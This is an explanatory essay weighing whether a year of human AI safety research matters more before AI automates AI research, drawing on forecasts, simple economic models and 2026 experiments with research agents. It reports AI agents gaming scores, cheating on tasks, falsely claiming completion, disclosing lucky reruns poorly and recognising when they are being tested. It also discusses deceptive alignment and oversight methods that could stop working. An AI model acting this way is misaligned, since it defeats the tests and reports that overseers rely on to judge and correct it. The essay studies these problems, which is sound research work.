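# The claim that human AI safety research matters most before AI automates research

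## What the claim says and what "crunch time" means

The claim is that one more year of a person's work on AI safety does more good before AI systems take over AI research than after. It is part of a wider discussion among safety researchers and career advisers about how long people will be able to influence the development of advanced AI. The usual conclusion is that anyone who wants to help should start soon.

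AI research and development (AI R&D) is the research and engineering that make AI systems more capable. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) describes much of modern science as choosing a direction, running experiments and sanity-checking the results, and AI R&D follows the same pattern. It needs computing power as well as people. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed in a February 2025 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that OpenAI spent about a quarter of its computing power on serving customers, half on experiments and a quarter on large training runs.

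Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* divides it into an empirical part, which looks like normal science, and a conceptual part, where people check results mainly by thinking about them. Empirical work includes training a model to misbehave and then testing whether a proposed remedy works. Safety research is broader and also includes AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious damage even if they try to.

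AI R&D can be automated to different degrees, and the claim concerns full or nearly full automation. Greenblatt described full automation as the point at which "even the best research scientists don't add much value". A company whose AI systems write most of its code can still be well short of that. Clark reports that engineers and researchers already hand more and more of their work to AI, but the speed of the work still depends on the people who choose the experiments and approve the results. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has worked on AI forecasting since 2018, made this point in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, where she said she cared less about how many lines of code AI writes than about the share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews.

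The pre-automation period runs from now until full automation. The automation period follows and lasts until AI is beyond human control or correction, which might take months or years.

### The algorithmic feedback loop

The algorithmic feedback loop could make the automation period short. AI systems that do research find better algorithms, which produce AI systems that are smarter, cheaper to run or both, and these new systems find the next improvement faster. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told the organization in May 2026 that this loop could be the most sudden of several in AI. In another, better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips. A further loop would form if AI and robots came to build the chips themselves. Both of those need physical construction, whereas the algorithmic loop can run on chips a company already owns.

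The loop will not necessarily accelerate, because each discovery adds research capacity but also uses up an easy idea and leaves harder ones. In a simple model, the outcome depends on *r*, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. On a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency lets a company run roughly twice as much AI labour. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If *r* equals 1, doublings come at a steady rate, and if it is below 1, they slow down.

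Todd said that the AI research workforce has grown by 30 or 40 per cent a year while algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, which would put *r* between about three and four. That is probably too high for AI researchers working with a fixed supply of chips, because the human researchers also had fast-growing computing power for their experiments. Greenblatt treated labour and computing power as separate inputs in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He still thought that progress would probably speed up at first, then slow as it approached the limits of what a given amount of computing power can achieve. His uncertainty was wide, and his 25th-percentile estimate was a pace barely faster than before automation.

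The claim can hold even if progress continues at its old rate, because human researchers might still have little to add once AI systems do nearly all the research. If automation speeds up progress, people may have only months to notice and deal with a safety problem they have neglected.

### Three meanings of "crunch time"

People in this discussion use "crunch time" for at least three different periods, and the differences affect what a person should do now.

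In 2021 Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, used "final crunch time" for the last few months or years before transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society. He added "final" because he was already using "crunch time" for the whole century. He had heard others say that most alignment work will get done in this last stretch, when researchers will have more powerful systems to study. If so, he reasoned, the job until then is to prepare. He suggested placing alignment researchers close to the most advanced AI development, learning the fields they would later need, and even working out how much rest makes each person most productive. In this picture, people will do much of the decisive work during that final stretch.

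Cotra's crunch time begins when AI is rapidly accelerating AI R&D and ends when AI systems become too powerful to control. She told 80,000 Hours that society should use this period to move as much AI labour as it can from making AI more capable to protective work, such as alignment research, finding and patching software vulnerabilities, defending against engineered diseases, and building tools that help people reach better collective decisions. She thought the world might by default have about 12 months between the automation of AI R&D and vastly superhuman AI, and she would much prefer ten years or more.

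Cotra's plan can fail in several ways. The window might last only days or weeks, too short to respond. AI systems might be brilliant at AI R&D and poor at everything else. She thought the most likely failure was that companies under competitive pressure would never redirect much AI labour to safety, whatever their published plans. Human choices therefore still matter a great deal during her version of crunch time, even though AI does most of the work.

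The claim is about the years before Cotra's window opens. Some people also call those years crunch time, or speak as if the window were already open. In April 2026, the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* reissued the Cotra interview as *It's Crunch Time*, with an introduction in which the host said that "crunch time is arguably here now" and urged listeners to get involved. This fits the claim well as a call to hurry, but if it means that Cotra's window has opened, the years in which human research matters most would be nearly over.

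Tyre's final stretch overlaps both periods. He measured it backwards from transformative AI, so it could begin while people still do most research and end after AI has taken over that work.

### The argument, and who makes it

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. AI systems may automate AI R&D soon.
2. Once they do, human research adds much less.
3. Research that people do earlier shapes how the automation period goes.
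4. So a person-year of human safety research is worth most before automation.

This claim is inferred from interviews in which Greenblatt and Todd each state parts of it. Neither interview explicitly links the leverage of human alignment researchers (how much one more person-year of their work changes the outcome) to the years before automation.

Greenblatt and Todd both say that automation may come soon. Greenblatt gave it a 25 per cent chance within four years, and Todd later reported that some forecasters with strong track records put the chance at 10 per cent for 2026 alone.

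The idea that human research will then add much less comes from Greenblatt's description of full automation, but he was describing research that makes AI more capable. To support extending the idea to alignment, Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a large part of safety research closely resembles ordinary machine-learning research, and that her friends who were getting big speed-ups from AI were safety researchers. This argument is weaker for conceptual work, where it is harder to tell whether an AI system has done well. It would fail in Cotra's unlucky case, where AI systems are good at AI R&D and nothing else.

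Todd told 80,000 Hours that as AI takes over parts of a job, the remaining parts become the bottleneck, and the people who can do them become more valuable. He expected this to hold for work close to AI development until AI can do practically everything. On that view, human researchers would become more valuable before eventually losing most of their value.

Greenblatt supports the idea that earlier research shapes later events mainly by recommending such research. The projects he listed for 80,000 Hours included methods for detecting misbehaviour from a model's internal workings, ways to decode reasoning that people cannot read, and work on training AI systems wise enough to take over decisions. But he also said that many of the alignment experiments he found most exciting need powerful AI systems, so researchers can run them only "relatively late", which was part of his case for working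 on control. Cotra was more direct about what to do early, recommending things that inherently take a long time to set up and that AI will be worst placed to do, such as stockpiling protective equipment or familiarising the public with the idea of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down.

Todd came nearest to the conclusion when he told 80,000 Hours that "the leverage and neglectedness of AI is going down" over time. A problem is neglected when few people and resources are devoted to it. He was talking about all work on AI, including policy, communications and running organisations, and he weighed the decline against the growth in a person's own ability to help. He had just described the view that if advanced AI arrives very soon, the world will be at its least prepared, with few people working on the problem. If it arrives later, more people will be working on it. In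 the four-step argument, by contrast, machines reduce the value of a human researcher. This could happen without any fall in neglectedness. If AI R&D became automated while safety research was still a tiny field, the problem would be as neglected as ever, but a new human researcher might still find little to contribute.

Both interviews also include broader statements of urgency. Qureshi, who interviewed Todd, introduced the episode with the line that "the hours you have left in your career matter more than ever", which applies to any career. In the Greenblatt interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, made the call for all hands on deck. Greenblatt agreed but did not say that human research would matter less later.

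### What the claim leaves open

The claim is about research, and people can influence events in other ways. Greenblatt described to 80,000 Hours a scenario in which a careless company leads the race by three months. He thought much of the hope in that scenario would rest on a small number of people inside the company. One of these people could have more influence during the automation period than in all the years before it, even if AI systems had made that person's own experiments unnecessary.

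The claim could also be true even if most safety work is done after AI automates research. Suppose, for illustration, that a thousand people work on alignment for five years before automation, and that AI systems then do the equivalent of a million person-years. People would have contributed about half of one per cent of the total. An extra human year before automation would still add one part in 5,000 to the work then available, while one afterwards would add about one part in a million. Whether the extra early year is worth more depends on how much it improves the AI systems' later work.

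A person can expect AI to do nearly all alignment research and still accept the claim. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* gives a reason to expect this: safety may need a lot of labour quickly, and humans are slow and few. The talk's proposed milestone is AI that can safely do alignment research at the level of top human experts. Early human research that helps reach this milestone would get almost all of its value from the research AI does later.

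The claim would still be true if the value of a human researcher kept rising until shortly before AI takes over the research, which could happen if Todd is right about bottlenecks. So "before automation" doesn't mean "as early as possible". The separate reasons for starting soon are that nobody knows when automation will happen and that most people need time to become useful.

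## Whether human research counts for less once AI does research

The argument for starting early assumes that human research will lose most of its value once AI systems can do research themselves. The simplest reason to expect this is that a company able to run one AI researcher can run many copies of it, making its human staff a tiny part of the workforce.

### The size of the AI workforce

In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt estimated how many human workers a company's AI systems could match if it automated AI R&D around 2029 or 2030. He estimated how much text the company's chips could generate and converted that into human work, which gave about 100 million human-equivalent workers. He divided by ten because AI systems might match people only by thinking at great length, which uses more of the chips' capacity. Full automation also needs researchers as good as the best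 in the field, such as Alec Radford, whom Greenblatt credited with many of the most important insights into AI capabilities. Because that quality might take still more thinking, he divided by ten again, leaving the equivalent of a million top researchers.

He then assumed fewer but faster researchers, since people working in parallel get in each other's way. He guessed that an AI researcher would work five times as fast as a person at any given moment and gain another factor of three by working around the clock. Handing easy subtasks to smaller, faster models might double the speed. Better coordination might double it again, because copies of one model can start from the same knowledge of a project. These factors multiply to 60, which he rounded down to 50, so a million researchers at human speed became 20,000 at 50 times human speed.

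He expected OpenAI to have 2,000 to 5,000 human researchers by then, and thought they might be equivalent to 200 to 400 people as able as Radford. On those figures, automation would multiply the company's research labour by 2,500 to 5,000.

Todd gave 80,000 Hours a simpler estimate in 2026. He said each company could use existing chips to run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million AI researchers, about 1,000 times the current workforce. He did not adjust separately for quality or speed. The two estimates assume different chips and count different kinds of workers, so their rough agreement only weakly supports either one.

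### The shortage of computing power for experiments

A thousand times more labour would not bring a thousand times more progress, because researchers also need chips to run experiments. Greenblatt modelled this with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs. In its simplest form:

speed-up = (labour multiple)^*a* × (experiment-computing multiple)^(1 − *a*)

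The exponent *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how much progress depends on labour. Suppose labour grows 2,500-fold while computing power for experiments stays the same. Progress becomes 50 times faster if *a* is 0.5, about 20 times faster if it is 0.38, and only about 1.5 times faster if it is 0.05. AI researchers also use chips that could run experiments, but Greenblatt guessed that they would need only a fifth of the computing power available for algorithmic research, which would make little difference.

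His own model added a penalty for working in parallel and, with the constants he favoured, gave a speed-up of about 50 at the moment of full automation. He thought that was probably too high and settled on a median of roughly 20, perhaps a little lower. For the first year, his median was five or six orders of magnitude of progress in effective compute, meaning the computing power that the old methods would have needed for the same result. He equated six orders of magnitude with four or five years of AI progress at the recent rate. Much of the first year's progress might come in the first six months, before good ideas become harder to find.

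That is close to the figure Todd cited from Forethought, a research organisation that considered five years of progress in one year quite plausible. A severe shortage of computing power for experiments could instead leave thousands of excellent AI researchers waiting for chips and hold the first year to the barely faster pace of Greenblatt's 25th percentile.

Nobody had measured how severe the shortage of computing power would be. Greenblatt suggested finding teams at Google that had accidentally received too much or too little computing power and checking how their progress changed. A better test would give some groups of researchers as little computing power per person as AI researchers would have. Even that would be an imperfect guide, because people need time to adapt to scarcity and no human team has a ratio of labour to chips close to the one he had in mind. He estimated that people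 had spent only about eight person-years on this kind of forecasting.

However, human researchers would still lose value in a slow outcome. In the simple formula, the value of one more researcher is proportional to the speed of progress divided by the amount of labour. If labour grows 2,500-fold and progress becomes 20 times faster, an extra researcher adds 1/125 as much as before. If progress becomes only 1.5 times faster, an extra researcher adds about 1/1,700 as much, because when chips are the scarce input, more workers of any kind add almost nothing. So if people and AI systems are interchangeable, both Greenblatt's median and his pessimistic case for AI progress support the idea that human research loses value.

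### Replacing researchers or making them more productive

Human and AI researchers may not be interchangeable for some time. The research group Epoch AI has divided AI R&D into more than sixty tasks, and AI could do some of them and not others. If AI does nine-tenths of a project almost instantly and a person must still do the rest, the project goes ten times faster, and each hour of the person's work yields ten times as much finished research. If AI does 99 per cent, both figures rise to a hundred. This illustrates Todd's point about bottlenecks, which holds until AI can do the last task.

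Researchers, forecasters and policy experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about whether AI will ever take over every research task. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways automation might go. AI might do a growing share of the work until human involvement falls towards zero, with progress either exploding or levelling off early. Some activities, such as conceiving whole research programmes, might resist automation and hold everything else to a human pace. Or further progress might keep requiring new kinds of human contribution, so that people remain central even if progress is very fast.

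If AI research explodes or levels off with hardly anyone involved, human research loses its value. In the other cases, people remain useful and full automation as Greenblatt described it never arrives. Workshop participants could not settle which case was most likely. Those who expected rapid progress could treat any weakness in current AI as something better software would soon fix, while those who expected a plateau could treat any success as showing only that the easy tasks had been automated first.

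People who remain in the process could also slow it down. If AI researchers work at 50 times human speed, each one loses the equivalent of 50 human working days when it waits a day for a person's decision. A company in a close race might stop consulting human researchers to avoid such delays, even while their judgement was still better than the AI's.

### Judgement in alignment research

David Africa, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, extends the case for the continued value of human research to alignment in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026). Africa argues that AI will automate a research task sooner if people can specify it clearly and check the result easily, and if feedback is quick and training data plentiful, but later if the task requires combining many fields.

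Africa expects AI to take over well-specified tasks first, such as running a defined experiment or implementing a method from a paper. In March 2026 he predicted that this work would be nearly fully automated within six to twelve months. He expects open-ended technical work, such as designing a new test for a particular capability, to follow more slowly. He thinks mathematical theory may lag behind experimental work by another six to twelve months.

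Africa expects AI to help much less with formalisation, which means turning a vague worry into a precise question. To test for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other goals, a researcher needs a definition exact enough to show that the test measures the right thing. AI can propose twenty definitions, but Africa thinks a person must still judge which one captures the concern. He predicted that AI would perhaps double productivity in formalisation, and that no larger change would come within 18 months. He expects strategic judgement, such as deciding which research directions deserve attention, to be automated last.

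If he is right, easier execution makes people who can choose problems well more valuable, because each good choice now leads to far more work. He recommends that funders stop paying for people to implement experiments and invest heavily in researchers with good judgement. His case relies partly on his view that formalisation already limits progress on alignment more than execution does. Researchers on three of the five agendas he considered reported explicitly that they had not found the right precise questions.

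The evidence for the slower half of Africa's forecast is weak. He calls the quantitative evidence on formalisation "thin", and for strategic judgement he relies mostly on the fact that nobody has claimed to automate it. He also allows that research taste, the knack of picking promising ideas, might be ordinary reasoning that AI can reproduce by searching through many possibilities. For example, Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that companies could train AI systems on many small machine-learning projects until the systems could predict results as well as the best scientists. The systems could then list many ideas, forecast how each would turn out, and pursue the best, without anything resembling human insight. This would work less well for alignment questions where nobody agrees on what a good result looks like.

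### Tests of AI on research in 2026

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of open-ended research. The researchers gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for experiments to produce a paper fit for a leading conference. An author of each original paper then graded the result.

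The agents did all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and compiling complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. But both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. In their own reviews, the agents found many of the flaws that the human graders later raised, but they responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures.

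One of the questions, from the UK AI Security Institute, is close to alignment research. It was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. Africa graded the agent's paper on this question and called its experiments and methods "bizarre". He had already argued that judgement was the bottleneck, and both graders knew that AI had written the papers, so they were not neutral. But the grader of the other paper, from the University of Toronto, gave an even lower score and also complained of poor reasoning.

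AI has done better on alignment problems with a measurable goal. Kirgis and colleagues list a 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which a team of agents looked for better ways to train a strong model using supervision from a weaker one. Alignment researchers study this as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. The agents did better than a limited human baseline. This difference fits Africa's forecast, because Wen's agents had a score to raise, while the persona agent had to decide what would count as an answer.

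Other results suggest that AI is less capable at execution than he predicted. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until they got a better score by chance, and they disclosed this poorly or not at all in their write-ups.

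Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data did better but still fell short of the original result. So did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper's text. Implementing a method from a paper is one of Africa's examples of work that AI should soon automate. Getting code to run is evidently easier than working out why a correct idea gives bad results, and that diagnosis also takes judgement.

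Epoch AI has also tested models on its staff's everyday work, which includes planning research projects and writing short articles. The October round gave six models 11 such tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including newer versions of both leaders, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. These tasks are only partly AI R&D, but like research, they require models to gather context and handle loosely defined work.

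Each of these tests measured particular models at one moment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities needed for AI R&D are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Owen and Bye likewise judge that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse than recent ones.

### A sharp end or a gradual shift

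The 2026 results fit a gradual shift from execution to judgement better than a sudden loss of human usefulness. People still choose the questions, notice when a result is worthless and decide when to start again. A year of work by alignment researchers who do this well may be worth more in 2027 than in 2025, because AI can carry out more of what they decide. The work of researchers who mainly implement other people's ideas may lose value well before research is fully automated.

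Even if the shift is gradual now, it could end abruptly. If progress is limited by the tasks AI can't yet do, human work is most valuable just before AI learns the last of them. If that happens for alignment research at about the same time as for AI R&D, the claim holds in a strong form, and human safety research matters most in the final years before automation. There might be little warning. Toner and colleagues point out that evidence of AI doing the most sophisticated research tasks, such as setting strategy, may not appear until shortly before full automation.

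The claim would be weakest if AI R&D became automated while alignment still depended on human judgement. This could happen because companies can measure gains in a model's capability much more easily than gains in its trustworthiness. Someone who could turn a vague safety concern into a precise question could then have thousands of fast AI researchers work on it, if the company assigned them to safety and could trust their work. A year of that person's time could be worth more during the automation period than at any earlier time, though the period might last less than a year.

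## Whether early research shapes what happens later

If AI systems end up doing nearly all safety research, the research people do beforehand matters mainly through its effect on that later work. The alignment researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel described two models of this effect in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025). In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, of which people do some and AI does more, and all that matters is whether the total is large enough. He thinks people are assuming this model when they make the common remark that most safety work will happen at crunch time and that work done now is marginal.

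In the multiplicative model, people become managers of AI researchers, and progress depends on how well they direct and judge the work. Human understanding multiplies the output of AI labour, so research experience gained today might be ten times as valuable later. Gietelink Oldenziel calls both models highly simplified. The additive model implies that people should concentrate on getting safe work out of future AI systems, while the multiplicative model implies that they should do alignment research now, especially on ambitious ideas that the next generation of AI will not make obsolete.

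### A simple model

The following formula, which is only an illustration, covers both models:

*S* = *H1* + *H2* + *m* × *A*

Here *S* is the total useful safety research, in person-years. *H1* is human work before automation, *H2* is human work during it, and *A* is the AI labour spent on safety. The multiplier *m* is how useful one AI person-year is compared with a human one.

If *m* is fixed, the model is additive, and a human year adds one person-year whether it comes early or late. So earlier research can shape later events only by changing *m*, and an early year is worth more than a late one only if it raises *m* by more.

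Suppose 600 people work on safety for three years before automation, a total of 1,800 person-years, and *m* starts at 1. The early share in the table excludes human work during automation. The table also shows what happens if human work raises *m* to 1.1, either in the three years before automation or in one year when the same 600 people direct AI systems.

| AI person-years spent on safety | Early human share of the total | Gain when *m* rises to 1.1 | Gain per early person-year | Gain per late person-year |
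|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.8% | 10,000 | 5.6 | 16.7 |
| 100 | 95% | 10 | 0.006 | 0.017 |

When AI labour is plentiful, making it slightly more useful outweighs all the work people did directly. But late work is worth about three times as much per person as early work, because 600 person-years late on achieve what took 1,800 earlier. Making AI labour more useful hardly matters at any time if there is little of it.

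Timing narrows the gap, because an early improvement applies to AI labour from the first day, whereas a late one applies only to the labour that remains. If companies spread the 100,000 person-years evenly over a year and the late improvement arrives after eight months, it adds only 3,333 person-years, or 5.6 for each person-year of late work, the same as for early work. The comparison therefore depends on how quickly people could find the improvement once automation had begun, and on how long the automation period lasted.

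The multiplier could also be negative. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that research done by AI could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. In that case, more AI labour would make things worse, and early work that prevented the mistake could be worth far more than a ten per cent improvement.

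### Learning to judge AI research

Early researchers could plausibly pass on methods for judging research. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that people can automate a task much more easily if they can tell whether AI has done it well. If they can't, AI systems may learn to appeal to their reviewers' biases or cheat on the tests.

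Carlsmith distinguishes between checking a piece of research and checking the process that produced it. Reviewers can look for mistakes in a paper, perhaps with AI help. They can also study how an AI system behaves on questions they can check, to predict how it will behave on the rest. For example, researchers could train a system on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones, then use the result as evidence about how it would do on problems too hard for them to grade. This evidence is worthless if the system deliberately behaves well only where people can check, so researchers also need ways to detect such deception.

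Evidence from several safety tests is also hard to combine, because the tests may share flaws. Suppose five tests each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous model. The chance that all five miss it is about one in 3,000 if their errors are independent, but one in five if they all share the same flaw. Bowkis and colleagues think research done by AIs will be especially prone to shared flaws, because copies of the same model have the same training. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment a company might release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the error. The methods for judging alignment research therefore have to work the first time.

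There is some evidence that early human work can make AI labour more useful. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents, built with Claude Opus 4.8, that try to fix one problem at a time, such as deception or flattery. Other researchers had already published tests for many of these problems, including MASK for deception and HarmBench for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. The agents could therefore measure whether a fix worked. Nobody has a comparable test of what a model knows but does not report. If researchers devised a good one before automation, they could open a whole area of alignment to AI labour.

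However, Carlsmith expects AI itself to do much of the work on evaluation. Once AI can run alignment experiments as well as the best people, it could test thousands of ways of supervising AI. For instance, it could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods help reviewers find them. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve similar problems in fields such as biology. Because AI or companies might do the same work later anyway, adding a human researcher now is less valuable.

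Carlsmith doesn't think this makes early work unnecessary. A company can repeat a training run ruined by a mistake in capabilities research, but a mistake in alignment could be irreversible. Companies might also automate AI R&D long before they learn to judge AI research in other sciences. Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work and few experts to grade it, and AI systems may need to learn from both. He writes, "Human labor still matters a ton here, especially in the lead-up to automation."

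This is a good reason to expect early work to raise *m*, but not to expect a large rise. Bowkis and colleagues report minimal progress, despite considerable effort, on training AI for tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. Three more years of research might produce little that helps, or the method that all later work relies on.

People who favour early work disagree about what it should produce. One reader of *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* replied that AI systems would not need expert human supervisors for long. The reader argued that better oversight methods would help more, because they would let companies use more powerful models at the same risk and would benefit every research topic. Gietelink Oldenziel answered that nobody can compare those risks scientifically without more fundamental research. If the reader is right about supervisors,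 researchers' personal expertise will lose its value early in the automation period, but the methods they publish could remain useful long afterwards.

### What AI can redo, and what transfers

AI may also repeat years of human research in days. The experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests how this might happen. In it, agents looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two human researchers spent seven days refining four of the most promising existing methods. They closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then closed 97 per cent of the gap in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

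Anyone who had spent the previous year improving those methods by hand would have seen the results overtaken in a week. But people had formulated the problem and defined the score the agents were trying to raise. The agents also tried to cheat. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and had the strong model choose it, ignoring the weak model. The human researchers caught this and disqualified the entry. In this experiment, early human work on the methods lost most of its value, but the choice of problem and the measure of success remained useful.

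The agents' best method also did not transfer fully. It closed 94 per cent of the gap on new mathematics tasks and 47 per cent on coding, but gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training systems. Anthropic tested only one idea, with a simple scoring method, so the failure might not mean much. Early human research carries the same risk, since a technique that works on a small model today might not work on the later model where it is needed.

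This risk is central to the case for doing the decisive work in Tyre's final stretch. By then researchers will have systems similar in design to the ones they need to align, and capable enough to misbehave in realistic and inventive ways. They can test solutions on those systems and develop theory from the results, as engineers in other fields have often done. Greenblatt's remark that many of the best experiments need powerful AI also supports this case.

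The argument was stronger in 2021, when Tyre made it, than it is now. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29 per cent of samples. Researchers can now study real AI systems that cheat or lie about their work. But they still can't study how a system behaves when it could take control, and they may learn more about that in the last few months than in all the years before.

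### Saving time when researchers are scarce

Some safety researchers think today's experiments are worth doing even though they are poor substitutes for experiments on more dangerous future models. They expect about 90 per cent of the important safety work to happen after a company trains the first model capable of catastrophe and before it decides to use that model internally. Each day of delay in that period might cost the company a billion dollars in revenue, and it might have far fewer safety researchers than the whole field has today. Months of work now could therefore be worthwhile even if they save only days or hours later. Early experiments could show which of two techniques to try first, produce reusable software, and reveal who is good at which kind of work.

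This is a good argument for preparation, but it doesn't show that an early year is worth more than a late one. If saving one late day justifies a month of preparation, that day must be worth at least 30 early ones. The argument supports the claim only for people who won't be able to work on the problem when it becomes urgent. That may be most people, because only a few will have access to the model inside the company. For someone who will have access, the late year may be worth more than all the earlier ones, though preparation would still make it more productive.

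Preparation can also do harm. People who have drawn the wrong lesson from a weak experiment may be slower to notice a fatal problem than people who know they have no answer. Defenders of the argument admit that newcomers especially tend to read too much into the exact numbers. Reusable software avoids this danger, but it is becoming less valuable to leave behind because AI agents can already do most of the engineering. Knowing which people have good judgement may stay useful for longer.

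### Directions that later research inherits

Early research also affects which ideas people and AI systems take seriously. Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that even a hopelessly incomplete line of research can help, because people can have AI systems continue it. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. He applies this especially to theories of agency and decision-making, which might take people decades to make practical. On this view, clarifying such a theory is worthwhile even in the last few years or months before AI takes over the research, and even if nobody expects to finish it.

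Anthropic's experiment offers some indirect support. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools for examining a model's internal workings. Without these, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still did almost three times as well as the human researchers. But prescribing a detailed workflow badly hurt progress. Human direction made AI labour more valuable here when it consisted of a few varied suggestions, which took far less than a year to write. Vague suggestions may not be enough for the theories Nesov has in mind, where the hard part is knowing what the question is.

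A research direction that humans pass on to AI is useful only if someone pursues it. In a reply to Nesov, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that company leaders, or the AI systems they trust, will decide what the AI workforce studies. A theory they don't respect may disappear, so researchers need to make their work credible as well as correct. Another reader expected that outside researchers could buy access to models nearly as good as the best and continue the work themselves. This wouldn't work if companies kept their best models private or used most of their chips for their own research.

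When later research builds on early ideas, good early work becomes more valuable, but popular mistakes also do more harm. A mistaken theory with a large following might attract thousands of AI researchers, and a standard test that measures the wrong thing might shape everything they produce. One critic of Nesov's argument guessed that short timelines make long-term theory about ten times less useful, partly because the same people could be working on the safety of existing systems or on policy.

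### How much AI labour goes to safety

All these benefits depend on companies using a lot of AI labour for safety. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that her plan for AI-assisted safety work needs both a window of at least six months or so that people can anticipate and AI that is good at more than capabilities research.

If either condition fails, AI systems will do almost no useful safety research, and nearly all the research available will be what people have already done. That strengthens the case for early research that is directly useful and weakens the case for preparing AI systems to do more. A short window also leaves little time for late human work. In six months, 600 people would provide only 300 person-years, a sixth of the early total in the example.

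Cotra also saw a way round the second problem. AI systems that are good at AI R&D could work on improving their own weak areas, such as moral philosophy or defence against biological attacks. That would weaken the case for early human research, because AI would raise the value of its own later work. But a company would have to choose to use its AI labour this way.

Cotra's main worry was that companies would redirect little AI labour to safety. As an illustration, she imagined a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable people putting only 100 of them to work on it. Over one year, these figures give the two amounts of AI labour in the worked example. With the smaller amount, the gain from a higher *m* falls from 10,000 person-years to 10, which greatly weakens the argument that early research will produce benefits through AI. Human research becomes a much larger part of the total,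 but so does late human research, so this is not in itself a reason to start early.

It does show how much the companies' decisions matter. Moving another 900 of those AI workers to safety for a year would add half as much labour as 600 people provide in three years. Cotra thought companies would be much more likely to manage such a change if they had already been gradually raising the share of AI workers on safety. Early work on company commitments could therefore have a large effect, though it isn't alignment research.

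In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) argues that automation will speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. Capabilities researchers have clear scores to improve. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, the best models went from about 20 per cent in 2024 to over 85 per cent by early 2026. A model can't fake a high score on such a test, but it can behave well on an alignment test because it knows it is being tested. Anthropic examined the internal workings of its Mythos model and found signs of this awareness in 29 per cent of test transcripts, although the model mentioned being tested in only about 1 per cent. Alignment researchers also face questions with no obvious score, such as what it means for a system to be aligned.

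If Lermen is right, human alignment research will keep its value for longer than human capabilities research, but people will have less time to use it. This strengthens the case for early work on oversight. People can't leave oversight to a trustworthy AI, because building one is part of the alignment problem. They also couldn't check everything themselves. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI researchers would produce about a trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day, while 1,000 full-time human reviewers could read about 100 million words. Reviewers would have to choose what to read from roughly 10,000 times more text than they could get through, so it would help to work out beforehand what to look for.

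Rapid progress could also make early oversight methods obsolete. Many current methods rely on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. AI researchers looking for more efficiency might adopt designs that do much of their reasoning without words, and those methods would then stop working. Lermen's argument therefore gives more support to early research that would still be useful after such a change than to research that depends on how today's models work.

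## When to start and what to work on

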